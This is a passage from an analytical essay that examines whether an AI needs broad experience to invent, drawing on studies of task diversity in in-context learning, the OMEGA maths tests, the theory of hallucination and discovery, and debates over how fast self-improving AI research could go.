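| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

The lower rows show that the amount of data and the value of ν matter more than the number of tasks. A thousand tasks do better than ten because they come with a hundred times as much data. Ten tasks with the same 10 million examples in total and the same ν do slightly better than the thousand, because the learner has fewer separate rules to work out. But ten tasks are much less likely to have a ν that high. If they resemble one another and ν drops to 0.05, the advantage of the extra data disappears.

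In the simplest case that Tripuraneni and colleagues analyse, each task is a weighted sum of the shared features. With ten features, nine tasks cannot cover them all, so ν is zero and there is no guarantee, however many examples the learner sees. Ten tasks are just enough if each contributes something the others don't, but a thousand near-copies of one task would be no better than that task alone.

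Breadth in this sense means covering the features that future problems will need. A machine with no experience of food or sport could still have covered every feature relevant to AI research. The proof also assumes that the new task uses the same features as the old ones. That is reasonable for a new kind of medical scan, but it excludes the case that matters most to the objection, where progress requires a concept that none of the earlier problems involved.

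### From recalling old tasks to solving new ones

The formula is an upper limit and doesn't describe how a real network changes as its training becomes more varied. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this change in small transformers, the type of network used in large language models. They focused on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

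Each task in their experiment was a list of eight numbers, w. The network received up to 16 examples, each with an input x (also eight numbers) and an output y. To get y, the researchers multiplied each number in x by the corresponding number in w, summed the results and added some random noise. The network had to predict the next y without being given w. The researchers varied M, the number of different lists w used in training, while keeping the total at 128 million training sequences.

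A network could succeed at this in two ways. It could memorise all M lists, compare the examples in the prompt with each one, and average the lists, giving most weight to those that fit best. The proper weight for a list is proportional to

exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Or it could ignore the lists it had seen and estimate w directly from the examples, using a standard statistical method called ridge regression. The difference shows up on new tasks. Imagine a network that has trained only on straight lines with slopes of 1 and 3, and then gets points from a line with a slope of 5. If it relies on memory it will settle on 3, which is the nearest slope it knows. If it uses regression it will get close to 5.

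When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the networks behaved as if they had memorised the lists, doing as well as possible on familiar tasks and poorly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, their predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Giving a network more examples of the same tasks pushed it towards memorising below that threshold, but made it better at tasks it had never seen above it.

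Every training task came from the fixed set of lists, so a network that memorised the lists perfectly would have had the lowest possible training error. The networks that generalised had higher training error than this. Larger networks needed more tasks before they generalised, presumably because they could memorise more, while penalising large weights reduced the number needed.

Later studies have found the same change in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports it for both regression and a task about drawing balls from urns. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that it still happens when the training tasks follow a pattern of their own, and that the point at which it happens does not depend on the test tasks. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), each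 task was a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another, and the training data included between 8 and 1,024 tables. Throughout training, the networks behaved much like one of four simple predictors, two that relied on memorised tables and two that could handle new ones.

Researchers can measure the variety of tasks in ways other than counting them. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) used one such measure in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* and found that more diverse training moved networks from a solution that worked only for tasks like those in training to one that worked for every task of that type. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon (2026) counts roughly how many separate directions the training tasks cover, which is close to the idea of coverage in Tripuraneni and colleagues' proof. In Kwon's simplified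 transformer, this kind of diversity also speeds up learning by shortening a period in which the network makes little progress.

These experiments suggest that varied training data can give a learner more than extra facts, by leading it to use a method instead of recall. But the networks were very small, and the new tasks differed from the training tasks only in their numbers. Ridge regression was available to the network from the start as a way to reduce its errors. In Boden's terms, the networks learned to explore a space, and the experiments did not require them to leave it.

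### Three kinds of generalisation in mathematics

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built *OMEGA*, a set of mathematics tests based on Boden's distinction between exploration, combination and transformation. They wrote 40 programs that generate problems about as hard as those in a competition for strong school students, and arranged the problems so that a model could be trained on one kind and tested on another.

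In the exploratory tests the new problem is a harder version of the old one. A model might practise counting the rectangles that fit inside a regular octagon and then have to count those in a twelve-sided figure. The compositional tests require two skills that the model has practised separately. For example, it learns to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial, and then has to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. (The answer is x² + 1.)

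The transformative tests look like the practice problems, but the familiar method is far too slow or fails. In one family of problems, a model practises counting the five-letter words it can make from three Cs, two As and two Ts by working through the possible numbers of each letter. In the test, it must count the words of length n it can make from three letters, with n − 1 copies of each. Listing cases would take far too long. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ strings of the three letters and subtract the three that use one letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

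Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with about seven billion weights. Each run used about 1,000 problems. Training helped a good deal with exploration, though unevenly. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty used in training and by 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, training on the four easiest levels did not improve accuracy on the fifth, which stayed at 3 percent.

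Combining skills was harder. After training, the model often scored more than 69 percent on the separate skills, but it usually improved by only a few points or not at all on problems that needed both. The largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points, and they shrank or disappeared when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a related one.

The model's score on the transformative problems hardly improved, and in many families it still got none right. In one family its score rose 10 points, but when the researchers read its working they found that it was still using the old method, on problems simple enough for that method to work. In another family, which concerned the rank of a matrix, narrow practice raised the model's score on ordinary problems by 56 points but lowered its score on the transformative ones, which call for a different method, from 70 percent to 40 percent.

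Sun and colleagues also tested four frontier models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. The models solved nearly all of the simplest problems and almost none of the most complex. Those results are a poor guide to current systems. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that newer models have contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. The training experiment is more informative here because it compares the same model before and after a known amount of practice.

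By design, the practice in each run drew on only one or a few types of problem, so the failures fit the view that breadth matters. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see diverse ways of solving problems before it can change strategy. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) comes close to testing this. The researchers took one pool of correct worked solutions to OMEGA problems and selected 50,000 that used varied steps and 50,000 that used similar steps. They trained a copy of OLMo3-7B, a model with seven billion weights, on each set, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning.

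On 500 test problems, with 64 attempts allowed at each, the copy trained on varied solutions solved 45.4 percent and the other solved 39.4 percent. Both copies had the same amount of data, so the difference of 30 problems came from variety alone. But the reinforcement learning had included problems from the same out-of-distribution pool as the test, so both copies had already trained on these kinds of problem. The score also combines composition with transformation, and the gain may have come mostly from composition.

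*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives separate figures for another model of about this size, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. On a sample of 100 compositional problems, the model solved 56 after studying worked solutions, 56 after standard reinforcement learning, and 60 after a version of that training meant to restore variety to its reasoning. The difference could easily be chance. Of 100 transformative problems, the model solved 42 before any of this training, and another 34 were of types that no version could solve. The choice of training could therefore make a difference on only about 24.

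The 42 problems also cast some doubt on the label "transformative", because broad pretraining may already have taught the model the cleverer methods, or many of the problems may not need them. Researchers can vary what a model practises in the final stage of training, but it is much harder to know which methods it had already met in trillions of tokens of text.

### What a sample has missed

The answers to OMEGA's problems follow from the rules of mathematics, but in most sciences a new claim can fit everything a researcher knows and still be false. A model that produces original claims will therefore produce some that are wrong. The statistical theory of how often this happens begins with a method for estimating how much a sample has missed.

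Suppose a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird will belong to a species new to her is 20 percent, the share of sightings that were the only one of their species. The reasoning is to treat one of the 100 sightings, chosen at random, as the next bird. Its species will be missing from the other 99 if it is one of the 20 she saw only once, and otherwise it will not. Turing had the idea for the method, and I. J. Good published it in 1953, twelve years before his paper on ultraintelligent machines.

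*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) applies this to language models. It treats the training data as a set of documents that each state one true fact. A monofact is a fact that appears exactly once, and the monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents. If the rate is 20 percent, about 20 percent of new documents will state a fact the model has not seen.

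A well-calibrated model will reflect this. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain, and a language model is calibrated if its probabilities match the frequency of facts in the world in a similar way. Such a model has to give about 20 percent of its probability to claims it has never seen. Kalai and Vempala assume that false claims vastly outnumber true ones and that the training data give no reason to think one unseen claim more likely than another. Nearly everything the model generates beyond its training data will then be false. The rate of these false claims, or hallucinations, is at least about

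monofact rate − calibration error

with small corrections for the size of the sample and the scarcity of true claims. A monofact rate of 20 percent and a calibration error of 2 percentage points give a hallucination rate of at least about 18 percent. Kalai and Vempala also describe a simple procedure that is calibrated and hallucinates at close to this rate, so nobody can raise the limit much without further assumptions. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, have since added further lower limits.

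Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on trained models. They found that it broadly held, but its strength varied with the model and the data, so the formula is more useful for identifying what raises or lowers hallucination than for predicting the rate.

The theory covers arbitrary facts, such as the year someone published a novel, which a model can learn only by being told. It does not cover facts that follow from a rule, such as 2.345754 being less than 8.754, which people can know without having seen it stated. Scientific discoveries seem to fall between the two, because existing knowledge makes some new claims more plausible than others without settling which are true.

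### A frontier of plausible claims

A discovery, like a hallucination, is a claim that was absent from the training data, but a discovery is true. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model would almost never make one, because it could not tell the few true unseen claims from the enormous number of false ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues changed this assumption. They divide possible claims into those in the training data, a frontier of plausible candidates, and a much larger set of arbitrary claims, almost all false.

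Given the training data, each claim on the frontier has a probability between α and β of being true. If every frontier claim had a probability of one half, a model that generated such claims would produce, on average, one hallucination for every discovery. More generally, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations on the frontier is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). Safer claims have a better ratio than more ambitious ones, but they are close to what people already know.

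Uzunoglu and colleagues then derive limits on the probability that a claim the model generates is a discovery. Leaving out small corrections for the size of the sample and the scarcity of true claims, these are

upper limit = β × (μ + c)

lower limit = α × (1 − ρ) × (μ − c)

where μ is the monofact rate and c the calibration error. The symbol ρ is the share of the model's unseen claims that are arbitrary rather than on the frontier. A model that cannot tell a plausible claim from an arbitrary one has a ρ close to 1, and its lower limit is close to zero.

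Suppose that frontier claims have a 10 to 30 percent chance of being true, that half of the model's unseen claims are arbitrary, and that its calibration error is 2 percentage points. With a monofact rate of 20 percent, the upper limit is 0.3 × 0.22, or 6.6 percent, and the lower limit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.18, or 0.9 percent. If the monofact rate doubles to 40 percent, the limits become 12.6 and 1.9 percent. For every discovery on the frontier, the model would generate between two and nine hallucinations there.

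The ranges overlap, so a model with twice the monofact rate could make fewer discoveries without breaking either limit. The result also depends on α and β, which Uzunoglu and colleagues admit are hard to estimate in practice. Under these limits, a high monofact rate could allow for discoveries, but experiments are needed to test whether models make them.

### New materials and DNA edits

Uzunoglu and colleagues experimented on two moderate-sized models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (about 20 billion weights) and Google's gemma-3-12b-it (about 12 billion). They trained copies of each on data sets of equal size, with monofact rates from 0 to 100 percent.

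One task, from materials science, required the model to give a crystal's exact chemical formula. The model received a list of chemical elements, some required properties (such as stability) and the positions of the atoms, but not which element each atom was. The training data came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database. The test used materials that first appeared in a September 2025 copy, after both models' knowledge cutoffs. The researchers counted monofacts by chemical system, which is the set of elements in a material. For example, water and hydrogen peroxide belong to the same system because both consist of hydrogen and oxygen.

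Discovery rose with the monofact rate in both models. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of materials that the model identified in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 21.3 percent when the training set had no monofacts to 27.8 percent when it had only monofacts. The share was just 22.5 percent at a monofact rate of 50 percent, so most of the gain came above that rate. The trend was similar with low and high reasoning effort, so more reasoning did not make up for less varied training.

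In the other task, the model received a 200-letter DNA sequence and a description of how a single edit had changed its activity in three types of human cell, and had to find the edit. Here a sequence counted as a monofact if it overlapped with no other in the training set by more than 150 letters. Discovery again rose with the monofact rate for both models. Because the results were similar in two such different subjects, they are less likely to come from some peculiarity of chemical formulas.

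The effect on hallucination depended on the test. When Uzunoglu and colleagues used held-out materials from the same 2024 database as the training set, discovery and hallucination both rose with the monofact rate, as the theory predicts. On the 2025 materials, 98 to 99 percent of the model's answers were new formulas whatever the monofact rate, so the share of unseen claims could hardly grow, and the extra discoveries replaced hallucinations.

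That outcome is better than the theory predicts, so the theory does not explain the main result. The Good–Turing estimate applies to new samples from the same source as the training data. As Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge, the 2025 materials came from a noticeably different mix of elements, and the prediction need not hold for them. The researchers also chose the monofact rates themselves, and selecting rarer examples for a training set does not change how much of chemistry remains unexplored. A more ordinary explanation may be that a model which sees many chemical systems once each has to learn regularities that apply across systems, much as Raventós and colleagues' networks learned regression when there were too many tasks to memorise.

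### Variety, repetition and other sciences

Uzunoglu and colleagues found that discovery rose with the monofact rate even when the number of chemical systems stayed the same. A training set with more monofacts usually contains more chemical systems, so the monofact rate might have mattered only because it correlates with diversity in general. To check this, they built training sets that all had 10,000 examples from 5,000 chemical systems, and varied only how evenly they spread the examples across those systems.

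But this test also gave some systems more examples. With no monofacts, each of the 5,000 systems had two examples. With a monofact rate of 40 percent, 4,000 systems had one example each and the other 1,000 had six. The model could have benefited from the single examples, from the extra examples of some systems, or from both. The experiment rules out the number of systems as the whole explanation, but it does not show that monofacts are the cause.

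The benefit disappeared when models made three or five passes through the second-stage training set instead of one. The extra passes helped models with few monofacts and harmed those with many, so discovery was roughly level across monofact rates. Rare examples were therefore most useful when the model saw them only once, perhaps because repetition encourages it to memorise them. With the extra passes, calibration error also grew most in the sets with the most monofacts, which is consistent with its role in the theory.

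In the test closest to the breadth-of-experience objection, Uzunoglu and colleagues examined whether varied data in one science helps a model make discoveries in another. They trained gpt-oss-20b on a mix of 4,000 materials examples and 4,000 genomics examples, and changed the monofact rate of only the genomics data. Materials discovery generally improved as the genomics data became more varied, though not at every step. With the most varied genomics data, it was slightly better than with materials data alone. A model trained only on genomics did much worse at discovering materials, and the variety of its data made no difference.

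It is surprising that DNA sequences help a model find chemical formulas. The comparison with materials data alone is weak, because the mixed training used twice as many examples. The comparison between mixed training sets is fairer, because they were the same size and differed only in the variety of their genomics data. Outside variety helped only in combination with knowledge of the subject, as with the scientists who did best by adding a few unusual sources to a conventional base. But the gain was small, and nobody has shown that the model applied an idea from genetics to chemistry. It may just have become less likely to repeat familiar answers.

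Uzunoglu and colleagues' paper is a preprint, and its measure of discovery is narrow. An answer counted only if it exactly matched the one in the database, so a model got no credit for a different material that would have met the same requirements. But the researchers also supplied the problem, the elements and a good deal of information about the solution. When they withheld everything except the elements, the success rate of the model with the most varied training fell from 27.8 to 13.9 percent. Finding a formula that fits a crystal someone else has described is useful, but it is closer to Le Verrier's search for Neptune than to Einstein's development of general relativity.

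All of this training came after pretraining and used thousands of examples, whereas pretraining uses trillions of tokens. Uzunoglu and colleagues leave open whether rare facts have the same effect during pretraining and whether that effect survives later training. If both are true, the enormous number of things mentioned only once in a language model's training data could be one of the model's main advantages as an inventor.

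## How much experience a language model has, and what kind it lacks

If reading counts as experience, today's language models have far more of it than any person. Liu and colleagues cite a high estimate that a person meets about 1.7 billion words by the age of 60, which is roughly 78,000 words a day in speech and writing. Developers trained the three open models in the study (models whose weights anyone can download) on 15 to 18 trillion tokens each. At three quarters of an English word per token, the comparison is

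15 trillion × 0.75 / 1.7 billion ≈ 6,600 lifetimes

18 trillion × 0.75 / 1.7 billion ≈ 7,900 lifetimes

These figures measure how much text a model was trained on, not how varied that text was. Thousands of websites may carry the same news story, and a model gains little from the thousandth copy. The figures also don't measure how much a model remembers or can use. They partly reflect how inefficiently models learn, since a chemist can qualify by thirty after reading and hearing less than a ten-thousandth as many words.

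Variety is harder to measure because AI companies rarely publish their pretraining corpora. One well-documented corpus is the Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2020. It combines 22 collections, including biomedical papers, American court opinions, patents, computer code, film subtitles, philosophy papers, e-mails from the energy company Enron, and a large sample of the web. Nearly all of it is in English. Meta reported that the training data for its Llama 3 models was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent computer code and 8 percent text in other languages. The text in other languages alone comes to over a trillion tokens, or several hundred lifetimes of reading.

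A language model has read more, about more subjects, than any human being. So the premise that a human-level AI would lack breadth is probably false for any machine that learns from so much text, if breadth means range of subjects. Someone defending the premise has to argue that reading is the wrong kind of experience, or that it leaves out something inventors need.

### What reading leaves out

The most obvious thing a language model lacks is bodily experience. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has popularised a rough calculation of how much data a small child takes in by sight. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each of the roughly two million fibres in the optic nerves carries one byte per second, the child has received about 115 trillion bytes, compared with about 72 trillion in a corpus of 18 trillion tokens at four bytes each.

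But most of what a child sees is the same few rooms, and people who have never seen anything can still do science. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that adults blind from birth mention fewer perceptual features of objects than sighted people do (that a pencil is cylindrical) and more functional ones (that people use it with paper). Function is usually what matters to an inventor. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lack of sensory experience may even help explain why language models tend to borrow how a thing works, instead of how it looks, when they draw on a distant subject. They add that lived experience may matter more in poetry, humour or visual art.

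Many current models also train on images, audio and video. In 2025 Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics, a version of its Gemini model that controls a robot's movements. Data on touch and physical effort is still scarce in training, because someone has to record it from robots or people at work, and no existing collection of such recordings is comparable to the web.

A model that learns from text also lacks the experience of acting and seeing what happens. Reed (2026) says in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most jobs, the available text is description, commentary and advice, not a record of the steps in doing the work. He compares training on it to teaching AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, from chess commentary instead of games. He thinks Claude can write compelling strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it. His main exception is programming, because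 programs are themselves text and the web contains an enormous number of them.

Newer systems called agents can act, using software tools to carry out long tasks. They can run a program, read the error message and try again, and some can operate an ordinary computer. Developers train them in practice environments, but Reed thinks this adds experience only slowly. He cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to correct a single observed failure. He has seen no compelling evidence that skills learned this way carry over widely to other tasks. In the experiments with small networks, the networks switched from recall to a general method once they had seen enough different tasks. This gives some reason to expect more transfer as developers build more environments, though the tasks in those experiments were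 much more alike than real jobs are.

Some knowledge is never written down because the people who have it can't put it into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, and found none that had succeeded using only written instructions. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, gives another example, from the psychologist Gary Klein. A firefighter ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed, and at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception. In a later interview he worked out what had bothered him. The room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire, and water had little effect, because the main fire was in a basement he didn't know existed.

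A machine could learn the same signs from recordings of enough fires, but it would not find them in a manual written by someone who could not describe them. The craft of AI research should be easier to capture, because researchers do most of their work on computers, where a company can record every command, program and result.

Language models also read little about failed experiments, because scientists mostly publish the ones that work. In 2016, chemists at Haverford College and their colleagues described a machine-learning model trained on old laboratory notebooks that included failed attempts to make crystals. They used the model to choose conditions for new attempts, and its choices succeeded 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for choices based on the chemists' intuition. A model that had read only the published papers would have missed much of what those notebooks recorded.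 This may be the easiest gap to close, because AI companies have records of their own failed training runs, and an AI agent can produce thousands of failures in a week.

The last gap is memory. A mathematician who has spent ten years on a problem remembers which approaches she tried and why she gave them up. A language model in use can at best search the notes it saved in earlier sessions. In each session, it is a bit like a newcomer who inherits a laboratory notebook and gets the conclusions but not the skill that came from reaching them.

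Continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it works, would be closer to human memory. In 2025 researchers at MIT built SEAL, a system that turns new information into training examples for itself and updates its weights on them. Its performance on earlier tasks declined as the updates accumulated, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually avoid this by training a new model on a mixture of old and new data. An AI system's successor can therefore learn from records of its work, but perhaps not until months later.

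### The era of experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton believe that machines will learn more from what they do than from anything people have written. Silver led the DeepMind team that built AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. Sutton, a Turing Award winner, helped found the field of reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) with Sutton's 2019 argument that AI's largest advances have come from machines learning with enormous computing power, not from people building human insight into them.

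Silver and Sutton divide recent AI into three eras, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* In the era of simulation, systems such as AlphaGo learned by playing games. The era of human data began with GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They date the era of experience from 2024, when AlphaProof helped earn a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by practising with software that checks every step.

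Silver and Sutton object to human data mainly because it doesn't improve as the learner does. Once a system has learned most of what people know about a subject, it can learn little from reading more of what they have written. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), Silver and Sutton want systems to learn from data they produce by interacting with their surroundings. A system that learns by playing a game, for example, gets better data as it improves, because a stronger player reaches positions that a weaker one never sees. Silver and Sutton expect this experience to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data" (quoted in VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*).

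According to Turing Post, they describe four changes. Agents would learn in continuous streams lasting months or years, whereas current models mostly have short conversations. They would act through sensors and motors as well as text. Their rewards would come from results in the world, so a health assistant might learn from whether someone's sleep improved rather than whether the person liked its advice. Finally, they would develop ways of reasoning that people don't use.

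Silver and Sutton thus agree with the objection that reading is not enough, but they expect machines to get the missing experience for themselves. This could be slow. The examples in *Learning from experience* (2026), a summary of the essay, include a health assistant that follows a person's sleep for months and a science agent that plans experiments and forms new hypotheses from the results. AlphaProof could practise much faster than either because its proof checker was quick and reliable. The health assistant would have to wait months to learn whether a new routine has a lasting effect on someone's sleep.

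### Whether practice needs the real world

Reed draws a more pessimistic conclusion from similar ideas. He expects AI to take over AI research, but doubts that a data centre full of automated researchers could produce a machine that was superhuman at everything. He argues that to get good at running a company or designing drones, a system needs to practise on problems that only the world can supply. More efficient learning wouldn't help where the relevant data don't exist.

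Reed gives two reasons to doubt that the machines could simulate the experience they lack. The first is that they could not tell whether they were learning the right thing from a simulation. He mentions that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software. The second, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that what customers want depends on preferences and knowledge scattered among millions of people, and some of it does not exist until they have a choice to make. Reed compares the self-improved machine to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing, and his predictions are worthless within five minutes of starting.

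This is a good argument about business and politics, but it gives the breadth-of-experience objection only limited support, because Reed makes an exception for programming, which is a large part of AI research. A machine might learn to design better AI systems without learning to negotiate a contract. But Reed identifies a difficulty that would affect AI research too. To find out whether a new continual learning algorithm would work in any job, an automated researcher would have to test the algorithm on a varied set of real problems. Without them, the researcher could mistake a worse algorithm for a better one. So breadth matters for checking an idea, even if the idea came from narrow experience.

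Research on human experts helps explain which skills a machine could practise quickly. Sotala describes expertise as a store of mental representations, which are learned patterns that let an expert recognise a situation and know what to do. People build these representations by trying things and seeing the results, and someone who practises without feedback may repeat the same mistakes for years.

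Experience therefore teaches people surprisingly little in some professions. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, who counted weather forecasters, chess masters, physicists and accountants among the good performers, and psychiatrists, court judges, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among the bad. Weather forecasters face much the same task every day and soon find out whether it rained, while intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and may never learn the answer. Daniel Kahneman and Klein, who had disagreed about how far to trust experts, came to agree that skilled intuition requires a subject with stable regularities, prolonged practice, and rapid, clear feedback.

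By this standard, much of AI research is closer to weather forecasting than to intelligence analysis. A researcher can change a small network, train it in an hour and measure the result. Testing whether an idea still works in a network a thousand times larger takes longer and costs far more, so even a fast learner would get few chances to practise judging which ideas will. The measurement is also useful only if the test reflects the ability the researcher cares about, which was Reed's worry.

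Sotala also gives evidence that practice in one general skill can make up for inexperience in particular subjects. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead, though they had no special expertise in most of the questions. One of them, Bill Flack, had to estimate whether investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He read about polonium testing until he was satisfied that traces could survive for years, then worked through how they might have got there. A machine could do the same for many questions at once. But the contest's forecasters found out whether they were right, so they had plenty of feedback on forecasting itself.

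### How much experience is enough

The older debate was about whether intelligence can grow at all without suitable surroundings. In 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural-network software Keras, published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

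Chollet argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He doubted that a human brain in the body of an octopus would survive for more than a few days, because the brain is built for a body with hands and a moving head. Children who grow up without human company don't develop human intelligence. A brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few intellectual challenges, so they couldn't have done what a brilliant person does today. If the environment sets the limit, then improving only the brain would add little to what the whole system can do.

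Yudkowsky accepted that any learner needs some experience, but objected that this doesn't mean it needs a lot. He asked why it should matter if a machine took three days to learn to use an octopus's body. He also thought the evidence from isolated children was weak. Human children have always grown up among people, so there was no selection pressure for a brain that could develop without them, but an engineer might still be able to build one.

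He used coin flips to show how a general learner can catch up with a specialist. Suppose a coin lands heads 73 percent of the time. A specialist knows this from the start. A general learner knows nothing about the coin and uses Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after M heads and N tails the probability of heads on the next flip is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before the first flip, the rule gives heads a probability of one half. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 67 percent. With the penalty used in language-model training, the specialist would expect to lose about 168 bits over 200 flips, because even she can't be sure of each flip. The general learner would expect to lose only about 3 bits more. It would also do well with a coin that landed heads 7 percent of the time, while a specialist who still expected 73 percent would do terribly.

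This shows that learning need not take much data, and it answers the claim that intelligence must be specific to one situation. But the coin has only one unknown quantity, and the flips take no time. If each flip took a year, the general learner would still need many years to catch up. A more efficient learner needs fewer observations, but how quickly it gets them can still depend on the world.

Yudkowsky's main example has the same weakness. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games and surpassed all human players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general system could not do the same for scientific reasoning, since humanity also taught itself. But the rules of Go fit on a page, so AlphaGo Zero had an exact model of the game to practice on. Humans had to test their ideas about nature against nature itself, which took thousands of years. They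 were slow for many reasons besides waiting for results, so a machine could probably do it much faster, but the example of Go doesn't show how much faster.

### Copies, speed and slow experiments

Luke Muehlhauser, who compiled *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, replies to Hawkins's point about training that a machine could get its experience quickly. He imagines a superintelligent machine with billions of sub-agents across the internet, each learning from its own surroundings and sharing the lessons with the rest almost at once.

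This reply works well against the claim that a machine would lack breadth. Copies start with the same gaps, but they can go on to have different experiences. If one works in a hospital, another in a chip factory and a third on a farm, a system that combined their records could have more varied experience than any person. People can't combine their experience this way, because a surgeon can't copy her training into a farmer. Loosemore and Goertzel similarly argue that if one machine became a world expert in a subject, its owners could copy it to get an instant community of experts, while people have to train each new expert from the beginning.

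However, Muehlhauser's machine is already superintelligent, while the objection concerns one that has only just reached the human level. Today's models could pool records from millions of users, but developers still have to turn those records into training data without making the model forget other things. Hospitals and factories would also have to let the machines in and share their data. Reed expects the owners of such data to have more bargaining power than they realise.

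The other common reply is that an AI could gain experience faster than a person. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, calculated that an AI thinking 1,000 times as fast as a person could read a book in one second and complete a college course in ten minutes. In a couple of weeks it could produce a lifetime's intellectual output, with all the "learning, growth, and experience involved". The arithmetic is right, since two weeks at that speed is equivalent to about 38 years. But Hall assumes that experience speeds up along with thinking. That is true of reading, proving theorems and running some simulations, but an AI on a farm would still see only one harvest a year.

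Hall was unsure that speed would be enough. He wondered whether a fast machine of average intelligence would just get a lot of work done, while one at least as intelligent as a research scientist would improve itself. His best argument for unlimited improvement was that anyone who could build a machine with human-level intelligence could build one that worked like the whole scientific community, and there seems to be no limit to what science can eventually learn. This deals with the worry that a single machine would be like a single ordinary scientist, as long as the machine's parts had different knowledge. But science learns by experiment, so a machine that copied the scientific community would have to run experiments too.

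How much those experiments would slow it down depends on how much of its time it spent waiting. If w is the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for the world, and the rest becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / [w + (1 − w) / s]

| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up of the project when thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 48 |
| 20 percent | 5 |
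| 50 percent | 2 |

Yudkowsky guessed that speeding up AI researchers' brains by a factor of 1,000 might speed up progress by only a factor of 50. Under the formula, that implies waiting now takes up about 2 percent of the time. That seems too low for research with long training runs, but he also expected the researchers to switch to smaller, quicker experiments, which the formula doesn't account for.

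Loosemore and Goertzel rely on this kind of adaptation. They admit that some experiments might be impossible to speed up, but they think a clever experimenter could often avoid the wait. For example, instead of letting a silicon crystal grow at its normal speed, a machine might get the same information much faster from tiny experiments. They also argue that research must still be far from any physical speed limit. Laboratories have fewer good scientists than they would like, and if they had more, some of them would find faster ways to run experiments. It would be a strange coincidence if research had reached the physical limit just as it ran short of scientists.

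The argument gives good reason to expect some acceleration, but not a thousandfold one. A field can be short of scientists and still depend on some results that take years. A drug company might design trials better if it had more researchers, but it may still have to wait ten years to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over that period. Many copies of the AI could follow many patients at once, which would make the answer more precise but wouldn't produce it sooner.

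AI research has an advantage over medicine because most of its experiments run on computers. The wait for results depends mainly on the supply of chips, which a million copies of a fast AI researcher would have to share for both thinking and running experiments. If a full-scale test took three months, a laboratory with enough chips for only one test at a time would get four results a year, however fast its AI researchers could think. To get results faster, it would need more chips or small experiments that reliably predicted the results of large ones.

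## Why a model may not connect what it knows

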